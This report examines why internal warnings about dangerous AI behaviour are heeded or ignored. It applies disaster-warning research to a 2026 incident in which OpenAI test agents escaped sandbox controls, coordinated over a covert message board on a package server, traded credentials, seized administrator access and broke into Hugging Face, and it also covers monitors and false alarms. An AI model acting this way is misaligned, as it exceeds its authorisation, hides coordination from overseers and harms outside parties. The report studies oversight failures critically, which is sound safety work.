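# Why internal warnings about dangerous AI model behavior are heeded or ignored

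## The path from a first alert to a pause

Companies that build AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, train and test each model for months, and their own staff often use it before customers do. During that time, a model sometimes does something dangerous, such as getting around a security control or using a password that nobody gave it. An alert is a sign of such behavior that a tool, a test or a person detects. It becomes a warning when somebody reports it to a person who can act on it. Escalation means passing the warning on to people with more authority or different expertise. The last step is a pause, in which the company stops a test, a training run, internal use or a release until it has resolved the concern.

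Some alerts never lead to a pause, and others lead to one late. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, an online repository for AI models and datasets, during a cybersecurity test. (An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a command line, to work through a task over many steps.) OpenAI's monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the test, and the company found out a week later, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

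Sociologists have studied the same problem for much longer in floods, hurricanes and chemical spills. *Communication of Emergency Public Warnings* (Mileti and Sorensen, 1990) reviews more than 200 studies of warnings and how people respond to them. Its account of how a person goes from hearing a warning to acting on it is a good starting point, though it needs some reworking to apply to a company.

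### Where a model runs, and what a pause stops

A training run adjusts a model's internal numbers, often for weeks, to make it better at its tasks. During training, the model may practice on realistic assignments with working tools, so it can do damage before it is finished. Pausing the run leaves the model unchanged, and the developer can resume later from a saved copy. In a post that the newsletter writer thezvi quoted, the reporter Alex Heath wrote that OpenAI had stopped training its next model, Astra, for two weeks and was holding back a larger run until new safeguards were in place.

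An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or is inclined to do. In its August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI describes one called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. Developers run such tests in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment from which the model should have no way to reach the company's other systems or the open internet. OpenAI switches off some safeguards for these tests to measure the most a model could do, so it relies more on the sandbox to contain the model. Pausing an evaluation is usually the least disruptive kind of pause, since the company loses only some test results.

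During internal use, a company's own staff work with the model, for instance to write code, so a pause takes away a tool they may have come to rely on. OpenAI paused internal use of a model it had trained for long-running tasks. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), a limited internal trial revealed kinds of failure that the tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI then created new tests from those failures and rebuilt the safeguards.

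Release makes the model available to outside customers, and a pause at this stage postpones or withdraws the release. A check at release would not have protected Hugging Face, though, because the model behind most of the intrusion was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

One incident can call for several of these pauses, sometimes days apart, so a company's announcement of a pause may not mean that everything has stopped. OpenAI stopped its ExploitGym evaluations on July 20. By July 23 it believed it had shut down everything that used the research model or closely related models, and on July 25 it stopped training and running the research model entirely. On July 29 it shut down another version it had since found.

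### Who or what can raise an alert

Much of the monitoring is automated. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes a monitor that OpenAI built on its GPT-5.4 Thinking model. It reviews the actions and written reasoning of the company's coding agents and sends suspicious cases to people. In March 2026, it reviewed each session after the session had ended, so it could detect recurring problems but could not stop a session in progress. Ordinary security software can also raise alerts. The alert that triggered OpenAI's response on July 19 came from a cybersecurity tool that had detected unusual account activity on an internal server.

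Tests before release are meant to produce alerts, but they mostly find problems their designers thought to look for. Employees catch some of the rest, often because a model does something odd while they are working with it. It is unclear how much employees catch that monitors miss. OpenAI's monitor reportedly flagged everything that employees reported independently, as well as things they had not reported. In a discussion of *How we monitor internal coding agents*, one commenter called that a low bar because it doesn't show how well the monitor would catch behavior designed to escape it. The comparison also can't reveal anything that both employees and the monitor missed.

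Outsiders can also notice misbehavior. METR, which tests AI models independently, catalogues agents' misbehavior in *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. Some of the catalogue comes from test results, but for incidents in real use METR depends heavily on what developers choose to disclose. It took 24 entries from public documents, 21 of them from Anthropic's system cards (the reports a developer publishes alongside a model), and companies supplied two more anonymously. The victim may also be the one who notices. Hugging Face disclosed its break-in on July 16, three days before OpenAI's own tool raised the alert, although at that point neither company knew whose agents were responsible.

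AI agents can in principle report one another, and METR used an agent to search the public documents for incidents. But in July, OpenAI's agents used their contact with one another to trade credentials and hacking techniques on an improvised message board.

### Six stages between hearing and acting

Mileti and Peek (2000), in *The social psychology of public response to warnings*, divide a person's response to a warning into six stages: receiving it, understanding it, believing it, seeing it as their own problem, deciding what to do, and acting. A person about to be flooded may not receive the warning if a strong wind drowns out the siren. People can also understand it differently. Mileti and Sorensen point out that the same flood warning makes one person picture a high wall of water and another a trickle around the ankles. FEMA's *Experiential Factors*, a training page from the US emergency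 management agency, notes that people who feel little personal risk put off acting.

Lindell and Perry (2012), in *The Protective Action Decision Model*, worked out a more detailed version that begins with three largely automatic steps, in which people receive the information, pay attention to it, and understand it. They then ask whether the threat is real, whether they need to protect themselves, what they could do, which option is best, and whether they have to act now. Anyone who cannot answer one of these questions clearly tends to look for more information or for other people's views. If the warning stays ambiguous, this confirmation-seeking, which disaster researchers call "milling", can continue until there is no time left to act. People often stall at the last question because protecting themselves takes time and money that they would rather spend on something else.

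Both pairs of researchers accept that people don't always go through the stages in order. Mileti and Sorensen give the example of a teenager who evacuates for the chance to skip school and party with friends. Lindell and Perry allow that a very credible or powerful source may get people to act without any explanation. This exception matters in a company, where a senior manager can order a stop.

The research behind the model is also uneven. There are many studies of the public, but most of those available in 1990 relied on simple correlations. Mileti and Sorensen could find only a few analytical case studies of how organizations handle warnings, plus three or four dozen anecdotal histories. In 2012, Lindell and Perry acknowledged that it was still not entirely clear what moves people to protect themselves. The stages are therefore best used as a checklist of where problems might occur, since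 they do not predict how often problems will occur at each stage.

### The same stages spread across a company

In a household, one or two people go through all six stages. Public authorities divide the work. Mileti and Sorensen separate the people who detect a hazard from the officials who decide whether to warn and from the public that responds. In a nuclear emergency, Mileti and Peek note, plant staff detect the problem but state, city or county officials usually decide on the warning, so the plant has no direct link to the people at risk. A company can divide the stages further, with a different person or team at nearly every one.

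Take an invented example. At two in the morning a monitor flags an agent in a training run, which has logged in to a shared file server with an administrator's password that it was never supposed to have. The warning can die at any of the six stages:

- Receive: the flag drops into a queue that nobody opens until Monday.
- Understand: the security engineer on call sees an odd login and takes it for a badly configured account. A researcher who studies model behavior would have recognized the pattern, but is not on the call list.
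- Believe: the researcher does hear of it, and assumes that the monitor has misread a harmless test.
- See as one's own problem: the head of the training run accepts that the login was real, and considers the file server to be the infrastructure team's business. The infrastructure team thinks the same about the agent.
- Decide: a director agrees that this is serious, does not know whether a director may stop another department's run, and calls a meeting for Thursday.
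- Act: the meeting votes to stop the run. The engineer who gets the instruction stops it, and misses two copies on another cluster of machines.

Nobody here is reckless, and each person's mistake is small, but the losses multiply. If each of the six stages let through nine warnings in ten, and the failures were independent, only 0.9⁶, or about 53%, would get through all six. Real failures are probably not independent, since a warning that convinces one person is more likely to convince the next, so the true figure could well be higher. Even the warnings that get through are delayed at each stage, and those delays add up.

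Each of these handovers has gone wrong in disasters. Mileti and Sorensen report that the mining company whose dam failed on Buffalo Creek did not see raising the alarm as its role, and public officials got no timely alert. After an explosion at a chemical plant in Taft, Louisiana, company staff explained the accident in terms that local officials could not readily use, which delayed the evacuation. At Mount St. Helens, people who had information about falling ash did not know whom to contact in eastern Washington.

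OpenAI similarly found in its own case that misbehavior by agents did not always fit its categories of safety or security incident, and that recognizing it could take several specialist teams. Among other remedies, it promised to make clearer who is responsible for each response, who may stop work, and who may approve restarting it.

### When a warning counts as heeded

A warning is heeded if it changes what the organization does in time to matter, even if the danger turns out not to be real. Several local governments ordered evacuations for Hurricane Allen that proved unnecessary, and by this definition they heeded the warnings. A good outcome is weak evidence that people handled a warning well, because it may be due to luck. Before the large eruption of Mount St. Helens, the US Forest Service wanted to clear people from land that a lumber company was harvesting, the company disagreed, and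 the two sides compromised. The volcano happened to erupt on a Sunday, when no one was logging.

The response delay is the time from the first alert to the first protective action. The National Academies' *Emergency Alert and Warning Systems* (2018) calls almost the same interval "protective action initiation time" and observes that there is nearly always some delay. A warning is heeded only if this delay is shorter than the time between the alert and the harm.

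On that measure, OpenAI seems to have reacted quickly to the July 19 alert, since it stopped the evaluations the next day. Any reaction to that alert would have been too late for Hugging Face, because the agents had been inside its systems between July 11 and July 13. But OpenAI may have acted in time to limit the damage to its own systems, where agents had gained administrator control of a cluster on July 19. Whether the reaction was timely therefore depends on whose harm one considers, and even more on which alert one counts as the first, because an internal team at OpenAI had noticed agents leaving one another messages as early as May.

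A company can have very little time to act on an alert. At Hugging Face, the agents went from running code in a single container to having administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. A company that needs a day to decide whether to pause would be too slow to prevent this.

### Where the comparison with public warnings is weak

Someone who pauses an AI model loses work, and the benefit may go to strangers, such as the users of Hugging Face, whereas a family that flees a hurricane pays for gas and a motel to protect itself. In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, thezvi quotes an OpenAI employee who took it as a good sign that the company had pulled a well-loved system for more testing, even though this slowed the company down. Families rarely get such praise for evacuating, since they are protecting themselves. If households hesitate to evacuate even when all the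 benefit is theirs, a developer has more reason to hesitate before pausing a model.

Developers do have something at stake, since the same agents also compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure. A mayor deciding whether to evacuate a town is arguably a better parallel, because other people bear much of the burden and most of the danger. But the mayor answers to the voters who might drown, whereas OpenAI does not answer to Hugging Face in that way. The parallel also returns us to the organizational side of warning research, which has the least evidence.

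A second weakness is that AI developers can rarely see or hear the danger they are warned about. According to the National Academies, people are more likely to accept that they must act when cues such as a tornado's funnel cloud and roar back up the warning. Mileti and Sorensen note that it can be hard to issue a flood warning on a sunny day. AI developers rarely have such cues, because the evidence is buried in server logs and transcripts. The closest comparison is with ionizing radiation and some toxic chemicals, which Lindell and Perry note give no environmental cue.

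Yet people respond quickly to chemical and nuclear accidents, and the National Academies attribute this to dread. So people can still heed a warning when a cue is missing, if the hazard frightens them enough. A misbehaving model probably doesn't frighten the engineers who work with it every day, because it is hard to keep dreading a common problem. OpenAI describes reward hacking, in which a model cheats to get a good score, as common in training and evaluations.

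Finally, AI agents, unlike a river, can deliberately look for another way around a barrier. After OpenAI discovered in early July that agents had taken over an internal server, it rebuilt the server and blocked the routes they had used. By July 8, agents had found a new way out to the internet. Unlike an evacuation order, which can stay in force until the water goes down, a protective step against an AI agent may stop working within days. Somebody therefore has to keep watching for the next alert.

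## The signals OpenAI had before its agents broke into Hugging Face

People at OpenAI came across the agents' misbehavior at least three times in the seven weeks before those agents broke into Hugging Face on July 11, 2026. In *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, Sabin (2026) wrote that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI did both, and the two faults have different remedies.

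OpenAI's own technical report of August 26 gives the fullest account of what people saw and did before the break-in, but it covers this in only about a dozen sentences. Most of its nearly forty pages are about the agents. Much of the story concerns a package server called Artifactory, which let agents fetch software without direct access to the internet. The agents also used it to post messages to one another.

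| Date (2026) | What people at OpenAI learned | What they did | Days until the break-in (July 11) | Days until the stop (July 19) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 26 (approx.) | A team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access | Nothing that OpenAI has described | 46 | 54 |
| June 27 | Responders traced a security alert to a hacking evaluation | On-call staff advised that it need not stop | 14 | 22 |
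| July 5 | Responders found that someone had taken over the package server | Rebuilt the server; evaluations resumed on July 7 | 6 | 14 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced a break-in | Contacted Hugging Face on July 17, as a customer | Already over | 3 |
| July 19 | A security tool flagged unusual account activity | Began stopping the evaluations the same day | Already over | 0 |

How long OpenAI took to respond depends on what counts as a protective action. The July 19 stop came about 54 days after the May observation and 22 days after the June alert. But OpenAI had taken the compromised server offline on July 5, about 40 days after the observation and 8 days after the alert. The longer figures seem fairer, because the July 5 repair protected a server and the agents were back at work two days later.

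### May 26: a team notices the message board

Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using the message board, and also saw agents accessing the internet against the rules. OpenAI describes this in one sentence, without naming the team or saying whether anyone on it told a manager, filed a report or investigated further.

Investigators later dated the board's first post to May 12, two weeks before the May 26 sighting. In it, an agent asked whether any other agent could upload a file it was missing. Investigators also found a file that an agent had written to the server on April 20. OpenAI does not indicate that a person noticed either of these at the time, so the May 26 sighting is the earliest known alert.

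According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know about the improvised message board on July 6, or understand why it mattered that agents were communicating. It is unclear whether nobody had told them or somebody had told them in a way they did not recognize as a warning. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, wrote on X in August that "we weren't aware" of the agents' covert communications at that point, which suggests that nobody had told them. When a reporter asked why the staff who knew had not passed the information on, a spokesperson repeated that the company could, with hindsight, have responded earlier.

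So the people involved have still given no public explanation. The team may not have seen anything alarming. To researchers used to models that cheat, a note asking for a missing file looks more like a curiosity than an attack. In that case, the alert failed at the second of the six stages, understanding. Or the team may have been worried but not known whom to tell, or assumed that the security staff already knew. These two explanations call for different remedies, and the evidence does not favor either.

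The delay after May also affected what the model learned, because OpenAI trained the research model behind most of the intrusion while the message board and the forbidden route to the internet were available. In some cases, training rewarded agents for exploiting parts of their environment that they were not supposed to touch. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs and found that this probing had increased as the run went on. The overall rate of unauthorized communication between agents stayed fairly flat, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data, rose sharply. Stopping the training in late May to investigate might therefore have produced a less troublesome model. OpenAI has not published the dates of these increases, so it is hard to know how much of the harm was still avoidable then.

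### June 27: responders trace the alert and let the test run

On June 27, a cybersecurity tool detected a port sweep inside OpenAI's research network: something was trying one connection after another to see which would respond. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that its agents were using the package server to exchange messages and to reach the rest of the network. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation.

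This alert got much further than the one in May. The responders received it, believed it and understood a good deal of it, but it failed when they had to decide what to do. They did not know that agents had gained administrator access to the server the day before, which responders discovered on July 5. On June 27, the on-call staff may have thought that the agents were merely snooping.

OpenAI does not give the reasons for the advice, but a plausible one is that the agents were taking a hacking test. A port sweep can look like normal work in such a test, and a responder who traces an alarming signal to an authorized test may well consider the matter resolved. But the test called for attacks on assigned targets, and the responders had just found agents moving through OpenAI's own network.

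It is also unclear who made the decision. On-call staff "advised", which suggests that someone else could have overruled them, perhaps the researchers running the evaluation. OpenAI does not say who could have, or whether anyone asked for a second opinion.

June 27 was a Saturday, and the next two alerts from OpenAI's tools came on Sundays, one of them the day after the Fourth of July. OpenAI does not discuss staffing, and the timing could be a coincidence, but whoever was on call probably saw each alert before the people who knew the evaluation best.

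Stopping the run that Saturday would have given the agents about a week less control over the server. It might not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because the agents that broke in came from evaluations that OpenAI launched after July 7. To prevent the break-in, someone would have had to refuse to start the next batch of evaluations until the company understood why the agents in the previous batch had behaved this way.

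### July 5: OpenAI repairs the server and restarts the tests

The agents' heavy use of the package server brought it down late on July 4, and OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on July 5. Responders opened a security incident at 19:50 UTC. This time they found an administrator-level takeover, including an unauthorized user account.

They took the server offline, kept a copy of its contents as evidence and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt server was running by 01:16 UTC on July 6, less than five and a half hours after they opened the incident. Over the two days they also removed a login that many agents had shared, blocked the routes the agents had used and restricted what agents could ask the server to do. On July 6, OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, the company that develops Artifactory. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on July 7.

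The response handled the software flaw well, but the flaw was only half of the problem. A large group of agents also kept looking for ways out and telling one another what they found, and the leaders of the response did not know this. Stuckey later wrote that the theory investigators were working on that day was "wildly different from what we know now". Eight days earlier, on June 27, responders had identified the message board on the same server, but that knowledge was lost between the two incidents.

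OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Agents with an impossible task had the most reason to look for a way to cheat. Removing those tasks might have considerably reduced the misbehavior, but someone who thought the problem was a vulnerable server would not have thought to remove them.

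The repair held for just under 47 hours. At 00:06 UTC on July 8, agents reached the internet again, and that afternoon they started a new message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that more than 50 agents joined the main board within a few hours of its first message. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. The attack on Hugging Face began on July 11, four days after the evaluations resumed. Around 700 of those agents took part, even though agents recognized that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

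OpenAI describes no alert that reached its staff during those days. Its monitoring of agents' written reasoning had focused on internal coding rather than research tests. The company estimates that the monitoring it has since installed would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. This estimate may be optimistic, because the system was tested against an incident its designers had already studied. It also assumes that the people paged would have stopped the test, which the people who investigated an alert on June 27 did not do.

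OpenAI's best chance to protect Hugging Face seems to have been on July 7, when it restarted the evaluations. OpenAI had proof of a serious compromise, the evaluations had already been interrupted, and it would have lost only some test results by keeping them off. A working server appears to have been enough for the tests to resume, and nothing in the technical report suggests that anyone first had to explain the agents' behavior.

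### July 17: OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer

On July 17, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to find out whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

In terms of the six stages, OpenAI received the news, believed it and saw it as its own problem. But it saw itself as a possible victim and apparently did not consider that it might be the source. Twelve days earlier, its responders had found a server controlled by test agents. Its records also showed that in May, agents had used other people's exposed logins to write to Hugging Face's site. OpenAI may not have known about the May activity yet, and it has no evidence that this activity was connected to the July break-in.

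This is the easiest signal to excuse OpenAI for missing. OpenAI describes the incident as the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking others without authorization. No culprit had been named, and few security teams would have first suspected their own tests.

The two days before OpenAI's next alert mattered mainly to OpenAI. Agents had again gained administrator access to the package server on July 13, and OpenAI did not find out until after July 19. If someone had asked on July 17 whether OpenAI's own agents could be responsible, the company might have found them two days sooner.

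### July 19: the alert that led to a stop

The alert that finally led responders to stop the tests came at 12:03 UTC on July 19, which was 5:03 a.m. on a Sunday in San Francisco. They began shutting down the ExploitGym runs at 17:37 UTC, five hours and 34 minutes later, and had blocked new ones by July 20.

This was fast compared with the previous weeks, but the agents kept working in the meantime. According to OpenAI's timeline, they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's cybersecurity monitoring tool. They took control of a machine that ran the package server, and at 16:48 an agent created another administrator account, which responders deleted eight hours later. At 17:34, three minutes before the shutdown began, agents solved one of the challenges the evaluation had actually set them.

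OpenAI began the stop because of activity in its own infrastructure, before it knew that its agents had harmed anyone else. It connected that activity with Hugging Face the next day. Responders found Hugging Face logins among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and when they contacted Hugging Face, they learned that it had already replaced two of those logins after the break-in. This fits the suspicion that a developer stops more readily when its own systems are in danger, though one case cannot establish it. The July 5 takeover also endangered OpenAI's systems, yet the tests were running again two days later.

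The cleanup gives an idea of how much the earlier responses had missed. In the first hours of July 20, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. OpenAI made the incident public on July 21. The research model's training ended on July 25, six days after the alert and about 60 days after the team first saw the message board.

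### The employees who emailed the executives

The May and June signals may never have reached anyone senior, but another warning did. According to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), two employees emailed top executives months before the incident with concerns that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible for the models to come out on time.

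The workers said that OpenAI introduced no additional security protocols as a result, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), which carried the newspaper's story. "Ignored" may not be the right word, since the executives read and answered the emails. They seem to have understood the concern but put the schedule first. The failure was therefore in their decision, and better reporting channels would not have prevented it.

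A longer Chinese summary of the article, 凤凰网's *美媒：OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026), includes OpenAI's reply. Drew Pusateri, a spokesperson, said the company takes every security report or concern seriously and has internal channels for raising them. He added that OpenAI was improving its practices, recognized that it had to move faster, and had slowed some of its AI development. As the summary reports his reply, Pusateri did not dispute the emails or the executives' answer.

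The employees were warning that the company might not notice a dangerous model, rather than reporting one. Later events largely supported their warning, since OpenAI now says that better monitoring would have caught the agents before they reached Hugging Face. But the published accounts omit what monitoring the two employees wanted, exactly when they wrote, and which models they meant. The release schedule also explains only part of what happened, because only one of the two models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was a commercial product. The other was a research prototype with no release date.

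The two employees told the newspaper that colleagues had raised similar concerns for months and that the company either dismissed them or acted too slowly. Some outside researchers had a similar experience. Patrick Wardle of the Objective-See Foundation, a security and privacy nonprofit, reported a flaw through OpenAI's official program in September. According to 凤凰网, the report went unanswered until Wardle contacted friends at the company and Stuckey directly, who responded promptly. His report concerned a product flaw rather than a misbehaving agent, but the case shows that an official reporting channel can work poorly.

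Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) cites five people who said that staff had taken security concerns to top leaders and the board even before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Some came away believing that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic. Those employees feared that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain the company's technology, so their complaints are weak evidence about how OpenAI handles misbehaving models, but they make it harder to treat the answer to the two emails as a one-off.

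OpenAI did act on a more recent warning from researchers. On September 28, it announced that it would not release its latest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because researchers had raised safety concerns. By then the company had been through a public scandal, and the week before, it had disclosed that its newest safeguards had failed to keep a model off the internet. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI had become better at listening or whether these concerns were harder to ignore.

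### What outside investigators examined

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety group, to investigate independently. They confirmed a great deal about the agents but did not examine the people involved. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between July 29 and August 16. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts, nearly all dated July 7 or later, and the contents of the main message board.

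METR states that OpenAI set the period under investigation as June 26 to July 13, which leaves out both the May sighting and the July 19 alert. The scope also excluded the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation process and its planned remedies. The investigators did not see OpenAI's technical report before it came out, and checking it was not part of their job. OpenAI could remove non-public information from what they published, but METR stated that the company had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions except where noted.

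OpenAI also hired advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its main findings. But CrowdStrike was assisting OpenAI's lawyers, and OpenAI does not say that CrowdStrike reviewed decisions such as the advice of June 27. Any account of who knew what therefore depends on OpenAI's own statements and on journalists' anonymous sources. Both have reasons to be selective, since OpenAI faces lawsuits and official inquiries, and employees who talk to reporters are usually unhappy.

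A fuller account may take time. In August, OpenAI announced a separate review of how it responds to such incidents, but it does not appear to have published the results by early December. It did outline some changes, including severity-based triggers for escalation and an expectation that teams will pause if they cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. The review it announced in September concerns the models' unusual behavior.

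Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who both worked on the Hugging Face investigation and could have helped fill the gaps, no longer work at OpenAI. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reported that OpenAI had dismissed them and a third member of its safety team around the start of October. OpenAI accused the three of mishandling sensitive information and did not link the dismissals to METR or the incident. Korbak, who was METR's technical contact, said the company told him in person that it dismissed him over how he had communicated with METR. In a joint letter, the three said they worried that OpenAI might use their firing to justify giving outside auditors less access.

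### How far hindsight excuses the response

OpenAI concedes that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have led to an earlier response. The qualifier about hindsight is reasonable, because anyone who knows about July 11 will pick out the few events that led to it and overlook everything else happening at the company. A port sweep also looks more sinister once the reader knows what the agents that ran it did next.

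Some of these signals were harder to recognize without hindsight than others. Missing the significance of the July 17 inquiry is almost entirely excusable, because hardly anyone would have guessed the truth. Missing the May 26 signal is harder to excuse, because the team saw internet access that was forbidden at the time. By June 27, responders knew that agents were moving through the company's network, and by July 5 they knew that someone had gained administrator control of a server. These facts were enough to conclude that the tests were out of control, even without foreseeing an attack on Hugging Face.

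The June advice is the hardest to judge, because OpenAI has not published how often similar alerts came up that spring and proved harmless. Letting one more run continue was an understandable mistake if on-call staff had investigated dozens of these alerts and found a harmless test behind nearly all of them, but a much worse one if such alerts were rare.

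## False alarms and what they do to attention

Whether OpenAI's on-call staff gave reasonable advice on June 27 depends partly on how many alerts of that kind turn out to be real. If a danger is rare, nearly all the alerts about it will be false, even when the monitor is accurate. That affects how a company should treat a single alert and may affect how carefully people read the next one.

### Why most alerts about rare dangers are false

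In an invented example, a developer runs agents a million times, and ten of those runs are dangerous. A monitor catches 90% of the dangerous runs and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. It therefore raises nine real alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so only about 0.9% of its alerts are real. This percentage is the monitor's positive predictive value.

The monitor flags 0.1% of harmless runs, but 99.1% of its alerts are false. These two figures are easy to confuse. Someone choosing a monitor will probably look at the 0.1%, but the person who has to open the alerts will find that almost all of them are false.

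In general, if *b* is the share of runs that are dangerous, *s* the share of dangerous runs that the monitor catches, and *f* the share of harmless runs that it wrongly flags, then:

positive predictive value = (s × b) / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

When danger is this rare, catching more of the dangerous runs barely raises a monitor's positive predictive value. It would still be only 1% if the monitor caught all ten. Wrongly flagging 0.01% of harmless runs instead of 0.1% would raise it to about 8%.

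The obvious remedy is to check each flagged run again. Suppose a slower, more expensive model does this and passes on 90% of the real alerts and 1% of the false ones.

| | Real alerts | False alerts | Share that are real | Dangerous runs missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor alone | 9 | about 1,000 | 0.9% | 1 |
| After the second check | 8.1 | about 10 | 45% | 1.9 |

A person now has about 18 alerts to open instead of 1,009, and nearly half of the 18 are real. But the system misses about two of the ten dangers instead of one.

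This assumes that the two checks err independently, but they may not, because a harmless run that looks suspicious to one language model will often look suspicious to another. If the second check let through 10% of the false alerts, about 108 alerts would remain, and only 7.5% of them would be real.

The share of alerts that are correct also depends on where the monitor is used. If one run in a thousand were dangerous, 47% of the same monitor's alerts would be correct. Staff who have learned from ordinary coding sessions that alerts are nearly always false should therefore not assume the same about alerts from a hacking test with some safeguards switched off.

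Several alerts from the same place also mean more than a single alert. A batch of 1,000 harmless runs should produce about one false alert. If false alerts were independent, the chance of getting ten or more would be roughly one in nine million. A cluster like that needs an explanation. The cause may be harmless, because a badly configured test can set off the monitor in every run, but real dangers can also come in clusters, as they did at OpenAI in July.

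### When a doubtful alert still justifies a pause

An alert that is probably false can still be worth acting on. Let *p* be the chance that the alert is real, *L* the loss that a pause would avert if it is, and *C* the cost of the pause. Pausing costs *C* whether or not the alert is real. Continuing costs nothing if the alert is false and *L* if it is real, so on average it costs *p* × *L*. A pause is therefore worthwhile when:

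p × L > C, which is the same as p > C / L

If a pause costs $2 million and would avert a loss of $500 million, pausing is worthwhile when the alert has more than a 0.4% chance of being true. Ignoring an alert that is 99% likely to be false has an expected loss of $5 million, two and a half times the cost of pausing. Even the unchecked alerts in the example exceed the threshold, with a 0.9% chance of being true.

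Pausing for all 1,009 alerts would cost about $2 billion. On these figures that would be worth it, since the pauses would avert $4.5 billion in losses, but it is hard to imagine a developer agreeing to it. Adding the second check is a much better option, because the developer then pauses only about 18 times, at a cost of $36 million. The check also wrongly dismisses 0.9 real dangers on average, which adds $450 million in losses. Before the cost of checking, the developer is still about $1.5 billion better off than if it paused for every alert, so it could spend up to $1.5 million checking each one and break even.

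The rule also supports carrying on after the second check has dismissed an alert, because the chance that a dismissed alert was real is only 0.09%. But all of this assumes that no harm happens during the check, and harm becomes more likely the longer the check takes.

Estimating *L* is the hard part. It includes only the harm that the pause would prevent, not damage already done or harm that would happen anyway once work restarts. Estimates of what a misbehaving model might do could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, and the break-even point would then be wrong by the same factor. If *L* is a guess about a catastrophe, people can make it large enough to justify stopping for any alert. The rule is more useful for cheap pauses. If stopping one evaluation costs $20,000 and the loss at stake is $10 million, the break-even point is 0.2%, and even if *L* were five times too high, the correct figure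 would be only 1%.

The break-even point also depends on whose losses the company counts. Suppose the company would bear a tenth of the $500 million loss and outsiders would bear the rest. If it counts only its own share, its break-even point rises from 0.4% to 4%. It would then carry on after an alert with a 1% chance of being real, although a pause would be better for the company and outsiders combined.

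The calculation so far assumes that each alert has no effect on the next. If an unnecessary pause makes people slower to respond later, *C* should also include the harm from that slower response. Research on false alarms gives some idea of how large that harm might be, though the results conflict.

### Evidence that false alarms breed neglect

In laboratory experiments reported in *Cry Wolf* (1984), the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz warned volunteers that they were about to receive an electric shock, called it off, and later warned them again. They showed less fear the second time, as measured by bodily signs such as heart rate. This is direct evidence that a false alarm can reduce fear of the next one, but people who are less frightened by a second warning may still act on it.

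False alarms have also been linked to casualties in real disasters. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared casualties from 1986 to 2004 across parts of the United States with different shares of false tornado warnings, holding other factors constant. Where the share was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries were 14% to 32% higher. The result held when they measured false alarms over different areas and periods. They also estimated that a national fall in the share of false warnings over those years had reduced deaths by 4% to 11%.

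These are large effects on an important outcome. But casualty figures don't show what people did when the warning came. The study infers that people had stopped responding, and a difference between places that the statistical model left out could produce the same pattern.

If the inference is right, a more sensitive warning system may not save lives. Simmons and Sutter found that false alarms affected casualties about as much as the length of advance notice did, and they doubted that forecasters could reduce casualties by catching more tornadoes if they also issued more false alarms. Simmons also told The Christian Science Monitor that he saw merit in reducing false alarms, in an article on the same trade-off titled *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*.

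The same thing could happen with the invented monitor. Suppose its owner makes it more sensitive, so that it catches all ten dangerous runs but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. The reviewers now get about 10,000 false alerts instead of 1,000. If they used to recognize 90% of the nine real alerts, they found 8.1 dangerous runs on average. To find as many with the new monitor, they must recognize 81% of the ten real alerts. If their attention slips so much that they recognize fewer, the more sensitive monitor has made the company less safe.

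### What alarms do to nurses

Hospital monitors go off very often, and medical researchers call the result alarm fatigue. Its potentially dangerous consequences include slower and less frequent responses by nurses, according to *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms* (Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues, 2017).

Bonafide and colleagues (2015) measured how long nurses took to respond to alarms in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time in a Children's Hospital*. They filmed 36 nurses for 210 hours and recorded 5,070 alarms. About 87% of the alarms in intensive care, and 99% of those on an ordinary ward, required no action. The more of these nonactionable alarms a nurse had been exposed to in the previous two hours, the longer the nurse took to respond to the next alarm.

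Nurses who had just had many needless alarms were probably also busy, so it is hard to know whether they had stopped believing the monitors or had too much to do. The remedy depends on the cause. Hiring more reviewers would help if people are overloaded, even if the alerts stayed the same, but if people no longer believe the alerts, the alerts have to become more accurate.

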